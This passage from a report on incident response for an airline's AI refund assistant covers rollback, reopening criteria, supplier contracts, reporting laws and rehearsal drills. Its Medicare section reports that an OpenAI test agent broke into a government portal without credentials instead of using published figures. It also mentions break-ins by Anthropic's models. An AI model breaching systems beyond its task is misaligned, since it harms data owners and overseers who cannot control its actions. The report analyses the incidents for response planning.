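Restoring the whole booking database from a backup would delete every booking made since the backup. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a smaller test, where restoring a file from a saved copy undid an agent's edit but also erased someone else's later edit. Merging the versions kept the later edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a further decision.

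*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether each action is fully, partly or not at all compensable. If the airline refused $250 that it owed, it can pay the money later. If it paid $250 too much, it can ask for the money back, but some passengers will have spent it, and chasing small sums may cost more than it recovers. The airline can't restore a family visit that a passenger cancelled because she thought she had lost the money.

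The corrections can also go wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model asked to choose compensating actions may hallucinate them. The airline should therefore calculate what it owes with an ordinary program and have staff approve the results. It must also check whether the call centre has already paid people who complained, so that it doesn't pay them twice.

### A first action for each kind of failure

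Security teams usually respond to an incident by isolating a machine and resetting credentials. These steps suit an intrusion or a stolen key, but most failures of a chained service need a different first step.

| Kind of failure | First action | Why the security reflex doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Update regression | Restore the last known-good release | Every machine is healthy and runs the version the airline approved |
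| Service-chain breakage | Open the breaker for the outside component, then queue requests or use a tested fallback | The faulty machine belongs to the supplier, and a new key reaches the same broken service |
| Control-plane misconfiguration | Restore the last approved setting, or remove the excess permission | The control plane sends the same setting to every other machine, and a new key may carry the same permission |
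| Cascading model failure, wrong content | Hold the last irreversible step, which at the airline is payment | Isolating one component doesn't remove the wrong output that others have already accepted |
| Cascading model failure, overload | Stop retries and limit new requests | Isolating a machine moves its traffic to the others and overloads them sooner |

A compromised connector, like the one in the Salesloft Drift attack, is a form of service-chain breakage, but responders should make an exception and revoke its access tokens first. If they can't yet tell an attack from a malfunction, they can revoke a suspect token and hold payments at the same time.

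### Criteria for reopening

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with extra monitoring and with criteria and approvals planned in advance. It lets each organisation set the numbers. Four criteria would suit the airline.

The requests that failed must now succeed on repeated runs. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate on those requests is below about 3/*n*. Running 20 failed requests five times each gives 100 runs and a limit of 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require running each request 15 times. An outdated rule in the index produces nearly the same error every time, so a few runs would show that the rule is gone.

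The regression suite must pass on the exact release that will go live, including the payment tool. Engineers should first add the failed requests to the suite, since the old suite missed the fault. They should also test similar requests, such as the same ticket with a different cancellation date, because a repair can fix the known cases without fixing others like them.

Traffic must then return in stages, with limits that stop the process automatically. On the first day, the airline could send 1% of requests to the assistant and have staff check all 200 decisions before any money goes out. It would expect two wrong decisions at the normal error rate of 1%, and six if the rate were still 3%. If the limit is five wrong decisions, the airline has a 5% chance of stopping a healthy service and a 71% chance of catching the fault if it remains.

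It could then raise the share to 10% and have staff check 200 decisions a day for three more days. With a limit of 11 wrong decisions out of those 600, the chance of catching the fault rises to about 97%, while the chance of a false stop stays around 4%. Some mistakes, such as a refund larger than the price of the ticket, should stop the process the first time they occur.

Finally, the airline must find and correct the faulty decisions already made. It should identify the affected passengers before the first stage of reopening, because responders may find that the fault was wider than they thought. It should finish the corrections before the assistant returns to full traffic. Waiting to reopen until every correction is made would slow the corrections, because the staff who know the fare rules would be busy handling new requests by hand.

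*Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that every external action should be linked to the records that justified it, so that operators who find a bad record have a limited list of actions to correct. Such links seem to be rare, since only 27 of the 435 works the paper surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

Those links make the search manageable. If the bad index was in use for 4.2 days, the assistant made about 84,000 decisions in that time. Suppose comparing the two years' rules shows which ones changed, and the logs show that 6,000 decisions relied on a changed rule. A program can recalculate those 6,000 and pass on only the results that differ. At 600 wrong decisions a day, it would pass on about 2,500 cases, which would take about 210 hours at five minutes each.

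The airline should also check a random sample of the other 78,000, in case the logs are incomplete. If staff found no affected decision among 300, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong, which is 780 passengers. They would have to check about 2,340 to bring that number below 100.

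## Dividing duties, notifying others and rehearsing the plan

The airline can correct its wrong refunds only if it knows when the fault began. If the fault is in the drafting model, perhaps only the provider knows when it began. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single company can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud companies, developers, business partners and the applications that use a model's output.

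Suppose a provider's update causes two extra complaints a day at each of 1,000 deployers. Each deployer would probably attribute two complaints to chance. The total is 2,000 a day, but the provider will see that only if deployers pass their complaints on, because its own servers record the requests as successful.

### What each company knows and can stop

| Company | What it knows | What it can switch off | What it should tell the others |
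|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Changes to its models, servers and filters; errors across all its customers | A model version, a group of servers, a customer's access | Any change that could alter answers, when it took effect and which requests it affected |
| Airline (deployer) | Its prompts, index, settings, refund decisions and complaints | Payments, its own components, its use of any supplier | Examples of wrong output, with times and request numbers |
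| Payment company (connector supplier) | The amounts it received and paid; changes to its data format; who used its keys | A key, a payment, the whole connection | Format changes in advance; stolen keys and odd payments at once |

Some faults show up only when two companies compare records. When the payment company reads dollars as cents, for instance, each company's own records look normal. A daily file of amounts paid would let the airline find the difference by the next morning.

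If the airline suspects a fault, it should hold payments without waiting for a supplier to confirm it. The airline is the only one of the three that can see both the decision and the passenger's complaint, and holding a payment wrongly delays it by a few hours. The provider has its own suppliers, such as a cloud company that has no contract with the airline, so any warning from them has to reach the airline through the provider.

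### The Medicare portal and a late warning

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published figures, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

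Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The times below are Australian, so the break-in falls on 19 June.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
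| From that record to OpenAI's email, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to somebody reading it, on 11 September | 35½ hours |
| From the first reading to the portal going offline, on 15 September | 4 days |

For at least a third of the 88 days, OpenAI knew about the hole and Services Australia did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had an earlier chance to speak up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

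The email went to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff checked that inbox once a day. If a warning about the airline's drafting model sat unread for as long, the assistant would handle about 29,600 more requests. At an error rate of 3%, it would get almost 900 of them wrong.

The first notice, an email of 10 September, also differed from OpenAI's later account. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and the ministerial briefing of 18 September repeated this. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone relying on the email would have had little reason to replace those credentials.

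Services Australia treated the email as a report of an ordinary software vulnerability. It confirmed the flaw, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute and National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, its security chief replied that the agency had focused first on the cyber incident. The government's systems had also missed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

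OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days. Anthropic's record from July supports him fairly well, since the company began notifying organisations three days after identifying break-ins by its own models.

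On 10 November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review but kept the review itself private. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But the third recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The fourth is to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

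The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It also wants a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, AI companies decide for themselves whether to report a breach by their agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament.

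OpenAI reached the portal as an outsider, so a better supplier contract would not have helped Services Australia. The airline could also receive a warning from an outsider, so its security inbox should alert the person on duty whenever a message arrives.

### Five terms for a supplier contract

With its own suppliers, the airline can agree on notice in advance. The numbers below are proposals, fitted to the refund assistant's traffic.

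| Term | What the airline could ask of its model provider | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a planned change to the model, its default settings or its output format; one hour after an emergency change | Staff who check 200 decisions a day need 19 days to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3% |
| Access to old versions | 60 days after the new version arrives | The airline may need the old version for replay or rollback well after it has switched |
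| Log retention | 180 days of records showing which version and type of server handled each request | OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, then had to look back much further |
| Staffed contact | A person who answers within 30 minutes, day or night | The assistant handles about 420 requests in that time |
| Help with replay | Up to 4,000 stored requests on both versions within one working day | About 3,800 are enough to tell 2% from 3% even if the two versions' errors are unrelated |

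The contract should define an incident by its effect rather than copy the US statutory phrase about lawful authority. For example, it could define an incident as any change or fault that makes answers worse, exposes data or stops the service.

The airline should accept duties in return. It could promise to send the provider examples of wrong answers within a day, with passengers' names removed, and to keep its emergency contact up to date. The payment company needs slightly different terms, with notice of format changes and a promise to report a stolen key within an hour of discovering the theft.

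Providers have reasonable objections that keeping an old model available ties up expensive processors and that 30 days' notice of every change would delay repairs. A provider could tie up fewer processors by offering the old version at a low rate of requests, enough for replay but not for full service. The objection about notice is weaker, because the term lets the provider make an emergency change first and explain it within the hour.

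Storing logs for a long time takes little space but is harder to justify on privacy grounds. If the airline kept 50 kilobytes for each request, 180 days of records would take up 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But those records would describe 3.6 million requests from people who may have mentioned an illness or a death in the family. The airline could keep version numbers, document identifiers and amounts for the full 180 days and delete the text of messages sooner, except in a protected sample kept for testing. Once the other text was deleted, it could replay only the requests in that sample.

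A small deployer may have to accept a provider's standard terms, but it can still pin its model version, keep its own logs and run a few hundred test requests every night. It could also choose an open-weight model as its backup, since with its own copy of the weights it wouldn't depend on anyone else to keep an old version running. Financial firms in the EU have more leverage because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance.

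### What an AI bill of materials can and cannot show

Companies can keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's dependencies, in CycloneDX or SPDX, two common software inventory formats with fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when a company learns of a problem or change at a supplier. When attackers stole Drift's access tokens, a company with a complete list could have looked up which of its systems used Drift. When a provider announces a model's retirement date, the company can use the same list to find every service that still calls that model.

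If the suppliers disclose enough, the list may also show that the main model and its backup run on the same cloud.

The list records what the airline installed but not what happened to a particular passenger.

| Component | What the list records | What only a run-time log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | Supplier, dated version, licence, retirement date | The answer it gave, and the server settings behind it |
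| Fare-rule index | Source files, build date, embedding model | Which rule the search fetched for this ticket |
| Router | Version of the rule file, models it may call | Which model handled the request |
| Payment tool | Supplier, interface version, owner of the key | The amount it sent and the permission it used |

After the bad rebuild, every entry for the index could be accurate, with the right name, the right owner and a recent build date, even though the index contained last year's rules. An entry for the date of the newest fare rule would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to think of adding it. A moving alias causes a different problem, because its entry stays the same when the provider switches the model behind it.

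The airline can connect the two kinds of record by generating a new list for every release and writing the release number into each log entry.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Some incidents also have to go to an authority. The table gives the main rules as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
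| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data | A security breach that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data, even by accident, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including airlines | Severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice | In force through national laws |
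| DORA | Banks, payment firms and other financial companies | A major incident in their computer systems | 4 hours after rating it major and within 24 of noticing it, then further reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
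| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's start date is more complicated than the table shows. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The article on reporting is in another part of the Act, but it applies to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates. A separate article already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

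The GDPR deadline may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches that pose a high risk. The airline's lawyers should check the current text before they write a deadline into the plan.

Suppose the airline is a large company based in the EU and has the four incidents from the severity scale.

| Incident | GDPR | NIS2 | Other laws in the table |
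|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure: an index rebuild restores old fare rules | No, since fare rules are not personal data | Arguable: the data lost integrity, and passengers' combined losses might count as considerable | Nothing |
| Update regression: a new drafting model makes 400 more wrong decisions a day | No | Doubtful: the service runs and nobody has damaged its data | Nothing |
| Service-chain breakage: the provider is down for an hour | No | Unlikely: refunds wait and flights continue | Nothing |
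| Control-plane misconfiguration: the model could read other passengers' bookings but opened none | Probably not | No | Nothing |

On this reading, at least three of the four incidents don't have to be reported. The rebuild might have to be reported under NIS2, whose definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. If the model had shown one passenger another's booking, the airline would probably have had to report it under the GDPR.

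The AI laws don't apply because the refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk and the airline doesn't develop frontier models. The provider may be a frontier developer, but wrong refund letters fall far below California's threshold. DORA covers the payment company, which would report its own major failures but not the airline's.

The airline owes passengers their money whether or not it has to report anything, so its plan should set its own deadlines for telling them. It could warn the call centre within an hour of putting payments on hold, and write to affected passengers within two days of identifying them.

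Legal deadlines usually start when the reporting organisation learns of the incident. If a supplier exposes passengers' data and waits 29 days to tell the airline, the airline's 72-hour deadline may not start running until day 29. The GDPR requires suppliers that process data for another company to inform that company without undue delay. It doesn't set a limit in hours, but the contract can.

Early reports are often wrong, as the Medicare email shows. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but Kwon drew the opposite lesson from the Medicare case. Reporting in stages, as under NIS2, addresses both concerns. The first message can be three sentences long if it separates what the sender knows from what the sender is still checking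 and gives a time for the next update.

The same slides distinguish reporting to an authority from sharing information among companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, shares information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and takes no part in mandatory reporting. According to the slides, sharing schemes should not trigger reporting duties by accident. Companies would presumably share less if warning another company could start a legal deadline for reporting.

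The forum's three categories don't cover an ordinary update that makes refund letters worse. Deployers who use the same model would need to post examples elsewhere, such as in a customer group or on a status page.

### What exercises have offered so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented incident without touching any systems. About 50 specialists from government and industry took part in June, and about 150 in September, when the scenario concerned an AI system in financial services. CISA used the discussions to develop its playbook for sharing information. A deployer can therefore learn more from the exercises about whom to call than about how quickly a team can find a bad update.

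In-Q-Tel's format is closer to the airline's problem. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide whether to keep using a tool they no longer fully trust, rather than how to remove an intruder. The airline's duty manager would face much the same decision.

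Brennen's slides argue for preparing this way but give no results from the sessions. A discussion can reveal that two people both think they are in charge, or that nobody has the provider's number. The airline also needs a rehearsal on a running copy of the service, because discussion can't show whether the payment switch works or how long a replay takes.

### A one-page plan for the refund assistant

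The plan has to be short enough to use at night. Every contact needs a name, a telephone number and a deputy.

| Kind of failure | Trigger | Who decides | First action | Last known-good state | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update regression | The AI judge flags 35 decisions in an hour, or staff find six wrong in a day's 200 checks | Duty manager | Hold payments, then restore the last good release | Last release that passed the regression suite; the tested backup release if the provider's model changed | Model provider, refunds team, call centre |
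| Service-chain breakage | Seven of 140 calls to a supplier fail within ten minutes, or amounts paid and approved differ | Engineer on duty | Stop calls to the supplier and queue requests; if somebody stole a key, revoke it | Last interface version that passed its tests | The supplier, call centre |
| Control-plane misconfiguration | Live settings differ from the approved file, or a forbidden test action succeeds | Engineer on duty; security lead if personal data may be exposed | Restore the approved setting or remove the permission | Last approved settings file | Security team, privacy officer |
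| Cascading model failure | The same error appears in two components' records, or retries reach three times their usual number | Duty manager | Hold payments and final refusals; stop retries if the system is overloaded | Last release in which all components passed together | All suppliers, refunds team, call centre |

If nobody can tell which kind of failure it is, the duty manager first holds payments and final refusals. Any member of the refunds team may ask for a hold, but only the duty manager may lift it. The manager's authority must apply whether the cause is an attack, an approved update or still unknown.

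The triggers will cause some false alarms. Even at the normal error rate of 1%, staff would find six or more wrong decisions among 200 about once every 60 days, and the judge would raise about two false alarms a week. The airline should raise the judge's threshold if staff start ignoring the alarms.

### Rehearsing an unannounced provider update

The airline can test the update-regression row on a copy of the service that pays into a test account. The organiser feeds it stored requests at the usual rate of 14 a minute. She then replaces the drafting model with one that gets 3% of decisions wrong instead of 1%, and leaves the model's name in the logs unchanged. Only she and one person at the provider know about the exercise.

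The first part tests detection. The judge has about a 60% chance of raising the alarm in any one hour, so it has about a 94% chance of raising it within three hours (1 − 0.4³). If it hasn't raised the alarm by then, the organiser passes on two complaints from invented passengers. Response time is measured from the alarm or the complaints, whichever comes first.

| Time on the clock | What the responders should have done | What the organiser checks |
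|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Declared an incident and held payments | Whether any money still reaches the test account |
| 30 minutes | Compared all versions with the last good release and found no difference | Whether they blame the index anyway |
| 45 minutes | Replayed stored requests and found that the drafting model's decisions had changed | Whether they used enough requests |
| 60 minutes | Reached a person at the provider and warned the call centre | Whether the first notice separates facts from guesses |
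| 2 hours | Switched to the backup release and passed the regression suite | Whether the checking model still runs |
| 3 hours | Listed the decisions that need correction | How many of the wrong decisions are on the list |

The hardest part is that the altered model keeps the same name. Responders who trust the version list may rule out the provider as the cause and spend an hour rebuilding an index that works. A handful of test requests could also mislead them, because the model still handles 97% of requests correctly.

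The responders should rerun requests whose correct answers they know and compare the results with the old model's stored decisions. If the new model adds errors without fixing any, about 390 requests give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. At six seconds each and 20 at a time, the run takes two minutes. The responders don't need access to the old model if the airline kept that model's answers.

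The organiser knows the correct result for every request, so she can score the responders' final list. In three hours the altered model handles about 2,500 requests and gets about 75 wrong. If the responders list only the decisions that the judge flagged, they will miss about 15 of the 75 errors. To find the rest, they have to recalculate every refund from the fare table.

In the rehearsal, the provider's contact should answer the usual emergency number and at first say that the status page shows no problem. The contact should hold off admitting that the provider made an update until the responders send examples with times and request numbers. If the provider won't take part, a colleague can play the contact, but somebody should still call the real number on another day and time how long it takes to reach a person.

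The airline should repeat the exercise after any major change to the service. It should also run it at least once at night with the duty manager unavailable, because messages can arrive overnight, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did at 2.42 in the morning.
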